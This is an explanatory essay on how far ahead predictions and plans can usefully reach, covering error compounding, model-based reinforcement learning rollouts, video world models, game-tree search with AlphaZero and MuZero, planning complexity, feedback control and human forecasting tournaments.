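Making predictions ten times more accurate extends the horizon tenfold in the fatal-error example, but adds only a fixed 2.3 Lyapunov times in a chaotic system. This is because predictions of a chaotic system are always slightly wrong, and each step multiplies the existing error. In the fatal-error example, small errors can't build up because every step is either exactly right or fatal.

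The simulation lemma doesn't help in the chaotic case. If the true next state is certain and the model's prediction is even slightly wrong, the model has put all its probability on a wrong state. ε_T then has its maximum value of 2, and the lemma doesn't rule out any error, however large.

Many systems lie between these two cases. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor L and adds a new error ε:

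new error total = L × old error total + ε

If the prediction is useful until the total reaches 1, the horizon depends on L much more than on ε:

| L | Horizon with ε = 0.01 | Horizon with ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no limit (the error levels off at 0.1) | no limit (it levels off at 0.01) |
| 1 | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| 1.1 | about 25 steps | about 48 steps |

A robot arm could meet all three cases. If it pushes a cup into a corner, small errors in the cup's position disappear. If it slides the cup across the table, they add up, and if it knocks the cup into a row of others, they multiply. In a learned model, ε itself can also rise as the rollout moves away from the situations in the recordings.

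### Less accurate models call for shorter plans

A planner should not always look as far ahead as its model can predict. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a program with an inaccurate model can collect more reward by planning less far ahead, even when computation is unlimited and the task rewards long-term success.

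They explain this as *overfitting*, or fitting chance patterns in the data. If a program looks only one step ahead, it takes whichever action gives the highest immediate reward, and errors in the model's predicted states cannot change its choice. As it looks further ahead, more policies could be the best, depending on what the model predicts. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and at a long enough horizon at least 256 of them could be the best. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one looks best only because of an error in the model.

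Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on the reward lost. If H is the effective horizon of the task, h the effective horizon used for planning, and n the number of recorded outcomes for each action in each state, their limit has the form

loss ≤ (H − h) + C × h²/√n

in units of the largest reward per step. The first term is the cost of ignoring the distant future. The second is the cost of trusting the model, and it again contains a squared horizon. C depends on the number of states, actions and candidate policies. If we treat it as constant, the limit is lowest when h is proportional to √n, so it takes four times as much data to justify planning twice as far ahead.

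To test the idea, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small random worlds with ten states and two actions each. A program estimated a model of each world from 5 to 50 short recordings, then planned with different discount factors. The task's own discount factor was 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. The discount factor that produced the best plans averaged no more than about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps, and it rose with more data. The effect is probably weaker in most real tasks, because in these random worlds the influence of an action fades within a few steps.

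They found the same pattern when the model was accurate but computation was limited. In a game about collecting rocks, a program chose each move by sampling possible futures. It always did best when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead, and that number increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

### Short rollouts from real states

A short planning horizon is a poor fit for a long task. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) addressed this by starting many short rollouts at different points along the task. Their program collects real experience, trains a world model on it, and then predicts a few steps ahead from many of the states that really occurred. The policy learns from all these rollouts. A five-step rollout can start at step 900 of a task, so the model doesn't have to predict the 900 steps before it.

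Janner and colleagues' first theoretical analysis suggested that the best rollout length was zero, meaning the program should not use the model at all. They had made a worst-case assumption about the model's error once the policy changed and the robot began to visit new states. When they measured this error, it did rise as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it rose more slowly for models trained on more data. When they put the measured rate into their formula, short rollouts became worthwhile.

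Janner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using a physics simulator as the real world. A four-legged robot learned as much from 300,000 steps of experience as it did from 3 million with a leading method that had no world model. A one-legged hopping robot learned best when the rollouts were lengthened from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough to predict 200 steps, but the robot learned less well from rollouts of that length, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. When the researchers ran one sequence of 450 hopping movements through the model a thousand times, the predictions spread out until the rhythm of the hops was hardly recognisable.

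Short rollouts also reduce the risk that a policy succeeds only by exploiting errors in the model. Janner and colleagues checked for this with the hopping robot and found that rewards in the model closely matched those in the simulator.

The method has since become standard. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that rollouts are kept below about ten steps because the error bound in the simulation lemma grows with the square of the horizon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses five steps in its example program and notes that training often uses 5 to 20 times as many predicted steps as real ones. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refines the method by estimating where the model is accurate and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

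### Generated worlds that last for minutes

Interactive video models, which generate a scene from a user's description as the user moves through it, produce much longer rollouts. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced a Google DeepMind model that generates 24 images a second, each based on the previous images and the user's actions. They said its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and its memory of how a place looked lasts up to about a minute. TechSpot reported that Google later told game developers that Genie 3 keeps a world consistent for around a minute.

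Genie 3's successor, Genie 4, appeared in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* states that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably the longer a simulation runs. The developers' announcements of the two models do not explain how they measured consistency.

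A simulator that generates 24 images a second makes 1,440 successive predictions in a minute. If every error were fatal, it would need an error rate of about one in 2,000 images to have an even chance of lasting that minute, and half that rate to have the same chance of lasting two.

*WorldRoamBench* (2026), an independent test, compared twelve interactive models, including Genie 3, over short, medium and long rollouts. The models continued to respond to the user's actions fairly well, but their average score for memory of what they had already shown fell from 65 out of 100 in short rollouts to 54 in medium ones and 41 in long ones. In the long rollouts, only Genie 3 and SANA-WM scored above 60, and seven models scored below 40. Good memory in short rollouts did not guarantee good memory in long ones. SANA-WM rose from seventh place to second, while another model fell from fourth to tenth.

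*WorldMemBench* (2026) moved the camera away from a scene and back in 260 test cases. The nine models it tested got worse with each return. Some that preserved still objects well were unreliable on events that should have continued out of view, such as a candle burning down. *WorldProbe* (2026) found that the content of a scene deteriorates faster than its visual quality. Newer models also decline, but they tend to level off and stay usable for longer instead of collapsing.

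Learned simulators that generate images usually get the contents of a scene wrong before image quality declines, which makes them look better at prediction than they are. If a planner needs to know whether a cup is still behind a box, a sharp image of an empty table would mislead it.

All these tests measure whether a generated world is internally consistent. A consistent world can still be a wrong prediction of the real one, so two minutes of consistency does not show that a model can forecast the real world two minutes ahead. Google DeepMind says that Genie 4 cannot yet accurately simulate real-world locations or interactions between several independent agents.

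### World models that guide actions

When a robot uses a world model to choose its movements, the predictions have to match the real world. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that predicts a compressed state, a list of numbers, rather than images. The robot gets a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new position. The program tries many sequences of actions in the model and looks for the one whose predicted final state is closest to the goal. The robot then performs only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

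It is hard to say how long the predictions stay usable, because the later ones only have to be accurate enough for the robot to pick a sensible first action. A person also can't check a compressed state by looking at it, as they could with a picture. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, recommends instead measuring whether such a model can still be used to reach goals and make good decisions as it predicts further ahead.

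*RoboJEPA* (2026) plans in much the same way. It also reports scaling laws that describe how a robot's world model improves with more training compute, and finds that they hold when extrapolated. How many more steps ahead the improved model could predict would depend on whether errors in the task fade, add up or multiply.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to play the video game Minecraft from recordings alone. During training, its policy practised only inside the world model, not in the real game. It was the first program to obtain diamonds this way, a task that takes many thousands of actions, and it substantially outperformed an earlier OpenAI system while using a hundredth of the data. The model bases each prediction on the last 192 images, about ten seconds of play. As with Janner and colleagues' robots, the task was far longer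 than anything the model had to predict in one piece. Earlier images are outside the model's input, so it has no record of a chest the player passed a minute ago unless the chest is still in sight.

### Language models as simulators

A language model can also serve as a simulator, predicting the situation that results from an action when both the starting situation and the action are described in words. In 2024 Ruoyao Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way on text-based games. When an action or event changed something, GPT-4 got the new state entirely right at most about 60% of the time. It had more trouble with changes that happen by themselves, such as water heating on a stove, than with the direct results of an action. If every step had an independent 60% chance of being right, only about 0.6% of ten-step rollouts would be right throughout. This illustrates how fast errors can compound,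 but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to current models.

Errors in a language model's rollout may not be independent, however. In the hand-raising story from *Beyond Memorization*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well four rounds ahead as one round ahead. If its errors had been independent, its accuracy would have fallen from 72% to about 27%. The model probably either worked out the rule and then applied it correctly, or got the rule wrong from the start. If so, its errors came mainly from misunderstanding the rule, though four rounds are too few to show how long it could keep applying a correct rule without error.

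### Remedies and what they cost

**Predicting in a compressed state** saves computation. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the robot version of V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generates images under similar conditions. A compressed state can also leave out details that would only add errors, such as the exact pattern of light on the cup. *H-JEPA* (2026) extends this approach by predicting at several levels. The higher levels predict further ahead and leave out whatever changes too fast to predict that far ahead. This method produced better plans with less computation, but its developers have not yet tested whether the gains hold when a physical robot acts and then observes again.

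The model cannot recover what the compression leaves out. If the state doesn't record whether the cup is full, the model can't predict whether a plan will cause a spill.

**Training on long rollouts** feeds the model its own imperfect predictions, so it learns to correct small errors, which means a smaller L in the equation above. But a twenty-step rollout requires twenty successive runs of the network for each training example, and the recording becomes less useful as a training target as the rollout continues. If the predicted cup has tipped over while the recorded one is still standing, the recording no longer shows what should happen next. Adding random noise to the recorded inputs takes less computation, and is one of several approaches that *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) reviews. The network then learns to handle flawed inputs, although random noise may not resemble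 the network's own errors.

Neither kind of training recovers information the model has lost, so developers add a memory of earlier images or states. According to the survey on video models, this memory grows with the rollout unless the program deletes part of it, and choosing what to keep is an unsolved research problem. Searching a larger memory also takes longer, which matters when the model has to produce 24 images a second.

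**Re-observing** is the most reliable remedy, because a new picture replaces the accumulated error with the error of a single measurement. This is why V-JEPA 2 performs one action at a time and Janner and colleagues start from real states. But the robot can see the result of an action only after taking it. If the cup is about to go over the edge of the table, the next picture will come too late, so the robot has to rely on its prediction.

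## Planning when possible futures multiply

A robot that cannot take a new picture before it acts has to compare its options in advance. Even with an exact world model, comparing them can take too much computation, because every action leads to a state with further options. With b options at each step, there are b^d sequences of d steps.

### How a search tree grows

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking two half-moves ahead (one move by each player) means examining 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions, and looking six ahead means examining about 1.8 billion. A thousandfold increase in compute lets a chess program look about two half-moves further ahead (log 1,000 / log 35).

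A program can skip most of these positions without changing its choice. Suppose it has found one move that keeps the game level. It turns to a second move and sees that the first reply it considers wins a rook. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can ignore the other replies to it. This method is *alpha-beta pruning*. In the ideal case, where the program always happens to examine the best move first, it needs only about 2 × 35^(d/2) positions to look d half-moves ahead:

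| Half-moves ahead | Full search | Ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

Ideal pruning roughly doubles how far ahead a chess program can search, but each further half-move still multiplies the work, so a thousandfold increase in compute adds about four half-moves. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 126 million positions a second during the match. At that rate it could examine about 23 billion in three minutes, enough to search almost seven half-moves ahead without pruning or thirteen with ideal pruning. Its designers reported an average depth of about twelve.

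### Many sequences, fewer situations

The formula b^d counts sequences, and many sequences can lead to the same situation. A van delivering to twenty addresses can visit them in 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. But the shortest way to finish the round depends only on where the van is and which addresses it has visited, and there are only about ten million combinations of the two. A program can use *dynamic programming* to work backwards from the end of the round, storing the shortest way to finish from each combination. It then finds the shortest round without listing every order.

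Dynamic programming also works when outcomes are uncertain. The standard model of such problems is the *Markov decision process*, in which each action in each state leads to the possible next states with known probabilities and earns a known reward. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) note that the time needed to find the best policy grows only as a fixed power of the number of states. They prove that the problem is P-complete, so using many parallel processors probably cannot make it very fast, as with predicting Rule 110.

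But the number of states can itself be enormous. Each extra parcel slightly more than doubles the number of combinations for the van, so a round with fifty parcels has about 3 × 10^16. A program that has to consider every state gains little from dynamic programming when the world has many independent parts.

### What is hard in the worst case

Planners usually describe a problem by its parts. In STRIPS, a classic planning language, a state is a list of conditions that are true or false. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it, and *postconditions*, which hold after it. For example, the action "load parcel seven" requires the van and the parcel to be at the depot. Afterwards, the parcel is in the van and no longer at the depot.

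Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has only two preconditions and two postconditions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists think PSPACE-complete problems, the hardest in this class, are harder than NP-complete ones, but nobody has proved this, or even that they can't be solved efficiently.

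Planning is hard partly because the shortest plan can be extremely long. Thirty true-or-false conditions allow about a billion states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them, as a counter passes through every number on its way to the last. A program can still check whether such a plan exists using little memory. It tries each state as a possible halfway point, then checks each half the same way, and so on. For a billion steps, it holds only about thirty states in memory at once, but the search can take an astronomical amount of time.

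Bylander also found easy cases. One is a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a standard test in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks. The robot can always put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest way to rearrange the blocks is NP-hard, so the difficulty comes from requiring the best plan. Similarly, the van can deliver its parcels in any order, and a fast method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a round at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided distances are the same in both directions.

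Three decades later, researchers still don't know exactly where the boundary between easy and hard planning lies. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, study planning in which each action has one precondition and one effect. This problem is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, but nobody knows whether it is harder.

Hidden information makes planning harder again. If a robot can't see the whole state, its best action may depend on everything it has observed so far. With one yes-or-no reading per step, there are about a million possible histories after twenty steps, and a complete plan needs an action for each. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete. They also showed that, even with unlimited time to prepare, probably no fast program could carry out the best policy.

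Even when a nearly optimal policy would do, efficient methods are unlikely to guarantee a result within any constant factor of the best, according to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. For tasks with no end, Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that no program can always tell whether a good enough policy exists, as *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports.

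All these results, like the NP-hardness proofs for protein folding, concern the hardest instances. Bylander accepts that methods that solve most cases efficiently are valid where approximate solutions will do, and he observes that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations.

### Sampling instead of listing

A planner facing a huge number of states can sample some of them instead of examining them all. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng described one way to do this in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2002). From the current state, the planner tries each of k actions C times in a simulator. It repeats this from every resulting state, down to a depth of H steps, then works back up the resulting tree. At each state, it averages each action's sampled outcomes and keeps the highest average.

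With k possible actions at each step and C samples of each action, a tree that looks H steps ahead has (kC)^H simulated outcomes at the bottom, regardless of how many states the world has. With two actions and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead requires simulating 3.2 million outcomes, and looking six steps ahead requires 64 million.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that this exponential growth is unavoidable for a planner whose only knowledge of the world comes from the simulator. If a reward lies at the end of one path out of 2^H, and nothing along the way shows which one, the planner can only try the paths. Lawrence's first premise therefore holds in this case, but the growth comes from comparing choices and depends on the planner having no way to tell a promising state from a hopeless one.

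### One AlphaZero search, step by step

Most real problems do contain such signs. A chess player who is a queen down is probably losing, and we can see this without playing out the game. A *value function* uses such signs to estimate how good a state is, so the search can stop after a few moves. A learned policy suggests which moves to consider, so the search can be narrow. If a program considers only three moves per position instead of 35, it can search thirteen half-moves ahead instead of four with the same 1.6 million positions.

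David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind combined the two in AlphaZero, which they described in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (2018). AlphaZero's neural network, trained on games against itself, takes in a position and returns two things: a probability for each legal move, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search then works like this:

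1. For each move the program calculates a score, Q + P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average value found so far after that move, or zero if the program has not yet tried it. P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of looks at the position so far, counting the first evaluation, and n is the number that went through this move. (The full formula also multiplies the second term by a slowly growing factor, left out here.)
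2. The program follows the move with the highest score. It repeats the choice from the next position, now from the opponent's side, until it reaches a position it has not seen before.
3. The network evaluates this new position. The program does not play on to the end of the game.
4. The value goes back up the path and updates the average for every move along it.
5. After many such looks, the program plays the move it has explored most often.

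Suppose there are three moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first looks might go as follows:

| Look | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move explored | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | B | … |

The network rated A highest, but A turned out slightly worse than it first looked, so the search moved to B and began to examine the replies to it. The search has not tried C yet. C's score rises slowly as N grows, so the program would try it too if the search ran long enough.

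AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero more than made up for examining fewer positions by choosing more effectively which ones to examine.

### Models that are right only about what matters

AlphaZero used the exact rules of chess to work out the position after each move. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn its own model (Schrittwieser et al., *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2020). Like V-JEPA 2, it predicts how a compressed state changes with each action.

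MuZero's developers trained its internal state only to predict the reward, the value and the choice of move over five successive steps, not to reproduce the next image. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a record across 57 Atari video games.

Christopher Grimm and colleagues worked out the theory behind this in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A planner uses its model to calculate, for a state s and a policy π,

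expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

where γ is the discount factor. Two models are *value equivalent* if they give the same answer for every state, every policy and every value function in the sets the planner cares about. Suppose an action really leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal chances. A model that always predicts one state worth 5 is wrong about what will happen every time, but it gives the same answer as the truth, so a planner that maximises the average loses nothing by using it.

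A lossless coarse description has to predict its own future exactly, whereas a value-equivalent model can leave out any detail, even a chaotic one, that does not change how actions compare. If one road has unpredictable traffic and another is always faster, a planner does not need to model the traffic.

The disadvantage is that the model depends on the goal. If the planner above must now be sure of getting at least 4, the model that predicts a steady 5 will mislead it. Grimm and colleagues show that fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and value functions they must handle grow, and in the limit only the true model may remain. Jinke He and colleagues found a practical version of this problem in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023). MuZero's learned model evaluated policies fairly well when they were similar to MuZero's own, but it generalised poorly to unfamiliar ones, which limited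 how much planning could improve MuZero's existing policy.

### What more search buys

Andy Jones measured how much search improves play in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained AlphaZero-style programs of many sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs' strength rose steadily with the logarithm of compute until play was nearly perfect. A program with twice the compute of its opponent won about two thirds of their games.

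Jones also found that training and search can replace each other. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position. Training is done once but search is repeated at every move, so a program that plays many games can save a great deal of compute by training more and searching less.

Search can improve the play of even a strong network. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program for Go, had a rating of 3,055 when it played the network's preferred move and 5,185 when it also used search. On this scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. MuZero kept improving in Go with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. In the Atari games, it stopped improving after about a hundred simulations per action, and its policy did well even without search. Schrittwieser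 and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Atari models were less accurate.

Language models can search too, by writing out longer reasoning or by making several attempts. Systems trained to do the former are known as *reasoning models*. Several tests have measured what the extra compute buys:

- In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation behind a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3. It solved 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. About 170 times as much compute halved the number of errors.
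- The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model solved 71.0% of problems from a US mathematics competition in single attempts. When it took the most common of 64 answers, it solved 86.7%.
- In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model continue whenever it tried to stop reasoning. Its score on the same competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of thirty, and then levelled off.

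These models are old, so their scores matter less than the pattern, which is similar to the one in Hex. Each further gain requires several times as much compute.

The returns also depend on recognising a good answer. Bradley Brown and colleagues reported in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that a model fixed 15.9% of a set of software bugs in one attempt, while for 56% of the bugs at least one of 250 attempts was right. Running tests on the code can pick out most of the successful attempts. Where no such check exists, the system can choose by majority vote, but extra attempts stop helping after a few hundred.

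Yang Yue and colleagues found a trade-off like Jones's in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models with extra training in reasoning solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt, but fewer when given hundreds. This training seems to have made good answers easier to find without adding new ones. Other researchers have reported that longer training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, so this result may not be general.

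Reasoning for longer can even make a model's answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, describes tasks on which this happened, for instance because models were distracted by irrelevant numbers in a simple counting question. Some uncertainty also remains however long a system reasons.

### Experts without a master plan

Sotala argues that acting well takes much less foresight than a search tree would require. He relies on Klein's *recognition-primed decision* model, which describes how experienced firefighters and other experts choose under pressure. While a novice compares options one by one, an expert recognises the situation as a familiar type, such as a garage fire, and immediately knows what to aim for, what to watch, what should happen next and what people usually do. The expert needs to simulate possible actions only when the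 situation is unfamiliar.

In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and then the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he did not know about. He had not predicted the collapse, but he knew what an ordinary kitchen fire should do in the next minute and noticed that this one was different.

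This combines the same elements as AlphaZero. Recognition works like a learned policy and value function, and simulation is a short search on top. Sotala himself makes the comparison with value functions. He concludes that no AI system could make one plan that covers every possibility, but that an AI might still adapt to new situations better and faster than people do, just as a strong player beats a weak one without calculating the whole game.

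The argument is persuasive in fields where people can develop this kind of expertise. Kahneman and Klein agree that intuition is trustworthy only if the field has stable links between visible cues and what follows, and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A lieutenant at his first fire would have had nothing to compare it with. Recognition replaces foresight by drawing on past outcomes, so an agent needs many past outcomes, either its own or recorded by others.

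### Steering instead of predicting

Critics of the argument from chaos add that an agent does not have to predict a system it can influence. The dispatcher with twenty parcels can keep a promise to the last customer without a better forecast. Sending the van half an hour early makes the plan *robust*, meaning that it works in most possible futures. The dispatcher can also use *feedback* by phoning the driver at eleven and changing the route. Or the driver can arrive at 11:40 and wait outside until noon, which makes the prediction come true. Professional pinball players similarly keep the ball on ramps where its path is predictable.

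Feedback can control even errors that grow exponentially. When a 1.2-metre broom stands upright on someone's palm, any uncorrected tilt doubles about every 0.2 seconds. An unnoticed tilt of a hundredth of a degree would reach ten degrees in two seconds, so nobody can predict which way an uncorrected broom will fall much more than two seconds ahead. But people can balance one for minutes because they react in roughly 0.2 seconds, so the error only doubles before the hand corrects it.

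As in the chaos formula, an error δ grows to δe^(λτ) during a delay τ, so an agent needs to predict only as far ahead as its own delay. A 15-centimetre pencil is hard for a person to balance because its tilt grows sevenfold during a reaction delay of 0.2 seconds. If a camera-guided machine reacts in a hundredth of a second, the tilt grows by only 10% between corrections, so fast reactions can take the place of prediction.

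A falling broom is unstable but not chaotic. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can also hold a chaotic system on a regular path. Small nudges can have large effects because the system is so sensitive to change, which also makes it hard to predict. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jonas Degrave and colleagues used a neural network to hold an unstable plasma in shape by adjusting 19 magnetic coils in a fusion reactor 10,000 times a second.

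All these controllers have fast sensors and enough force to cancel each error while it is small. Nobody has either for the atmosphere. A small nudge to the air might determine where a storm goes three weeks later, but choosing the right nudge would require a three-week forecast that we don't have.

Lawrence's fourth premise, that intelligent decisions depend on predictions, holds in all these cases. But the predictions can be short-range, so the way errors accumulate over long horizons often matters little.

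### When a long forecast is worth having

In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen asked how much long-range prediction is worth to someone who can adapt. In their economic model, a decision-maker tries to keep up with changing conditions and incurs costs both for being out of step and for changing course, especially by a large amount at once. They conclude that short-range predictability can matter much more than long-range predictability, even when changing course is expensive and the decision-maker cares a great deal about a very uncertain distant future.

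A simple model of this kind makes the reason visible. Suppose a delivery firm adjusts its fleet every year. Its yearly loss is the square of the gap between its fleet and the demand, plus a cost factor times the square of the change in its fleet. The best plan weighs expected demand in future years, and the weights fall by a constant ratio with each year. If the firm values all years equally, expected demand counts as follows, compared with demand this year:

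| Cost factor for changing the fleet | Demand in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.8% | less than 0.01% |
| 10 | 73% | 21% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% | 37% |

When vans are easy to buy and sell, a perfect ten-year forecast is almost worthless, because the firm can respond to each year as it comes. The harder it is to change the fleet, the further ahead the firm has to look. The calculation assumes that the firm can always adjust at some price, so it has little bearing on irreversible decisions.

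### Slow feedback, irreversible actions and opponents

An agent can correct a mistake only after learning of it. Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira estimated in 2014 that an emission of carbon dioxide causes the most warming about ten years later, and that much of that warming lasts for more than a century. A government that waits to observe the warming before it acts has already committed itself to more warming. A long forecast is valuable here, although a coarse one may be enough, since the decision depends on average temperatures rather than the weather on a particular day. Slow feedback also weakens Sotala's alternative, as it does for intelligence analysts.

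Foresight is worth more when an action can't be reversed. Suppose a firm can build a depot for £10 million but can never resell it. The depot will be worth £16 million if demand grows and £6 million if it does not, and the two are equally likely. Building now gains £1 million on average. A firm with a perfect forecast would build only if demand would grow, and would gain £3 million on average. If the firm can wait a year to see whether demand grows, it also gains £3 million on average, so the forecast adds nothing. If a rival will take the site in the meantime, the firm can't wait, and the forecast is worth £2 million.

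Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out in 1974 that keeping options open has value in itself when information is still to come. An agent can often avoid a fatal mistake without predicting events in detail. A driver who keeps a two-second gap does not need to know whether the car in front will brake. Such caution takes time or money that an agent competing with others may not be able to spare.

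Opponents are a harder test, because they look for situations where a learned shortcut fails. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, a leading Go program that works much like AlphaZero. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it would lose to ordinary amateurs. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and misjudge the danger the ring was in. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the program won more than 70% of games. Amateur players learned the trick and used it to beat strong programs.

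KataGo's value function had been reliable against opponents like KataGo, which never built such positions. Search could not correct the error because the capture was too many moves ahead and the value function kept rating the position as safe. The same group later added defences, but newly trained attackers got around them.

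## How well people and AI systems forecast human affairs

A Go program can fall into a trap even though it can list every legal move. People who forecast an election or a war have no such list, and they often disagree about what drives events. Researchers have to measure the forecast horizon for human affairs by collecting forecasts and comparing them with what happened, because nobody can calculate it as one can for a pinball.

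### The Brier score

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a finance minister will still be in office at the end of the year. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If the minister stays, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If she leaves, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

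Some researchers add up the squared differences for both outcomes, "she stays" and "she goes", which doubles every score. On this scale the same forecast scores 0.08 or 1.28, depending on the outcome, and 50% always scores 0.5. Both scales are common, so a Brier score means little unless we know its scale.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. On the first scale, a forecaster who believes the chance is 80% and reports 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she claims to be certain, her expected score is 0.2, which is worse. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) calls a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper".

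### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to put probabilities on political and economic events, some of them years away. He reported the results for 284 experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Kahneman and Klein, whom Sotala quotes, write that the experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained people who read newspapers. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner later wrote that the experts' accuracy declined as they forecast further ahead, approaching chance at about five years.

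*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) recounts that experts with less need for a definite answer, whom Tetlock called "foxes", forecast less badly than those with more need for one, whom he called "hedgehogs".

In 2011 Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers launched the Good Judgment Project. It was one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the tournament lasted until 2015 and drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone.

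After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters together in elite teams, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* describes. These "superforecasters" had a Brier score of 0.25 at the end of that year, compared with 0.37 for the project's other forecasters, on the scale from 0 to 2. Someone who is always 80% confident, and is right 80% of the time, scores 0.32, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. By the same calculation, 0.25 corresponds to being right about 85% of the time and 0.37 to about 75%.

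Figures for the best later scores differ. Sotala gives 0.07 for the superforecasters' second year, while AI Impacts puts the best of them near 0.13. A mix-up of scales may explain the difference, since 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1 equals 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 2.

The top 2% of any group of forecasters will include some who were merely lucky, and their scores should get worse the next year. Mellers and colleagues report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that the top forecasters' scores did not get worse in either of the two following years. This is good evidence of skill, although working in elite teams may also have made them better. Mellers and colleagues (2014) had earlier found that training in probability and working in teams both improved forecasts.

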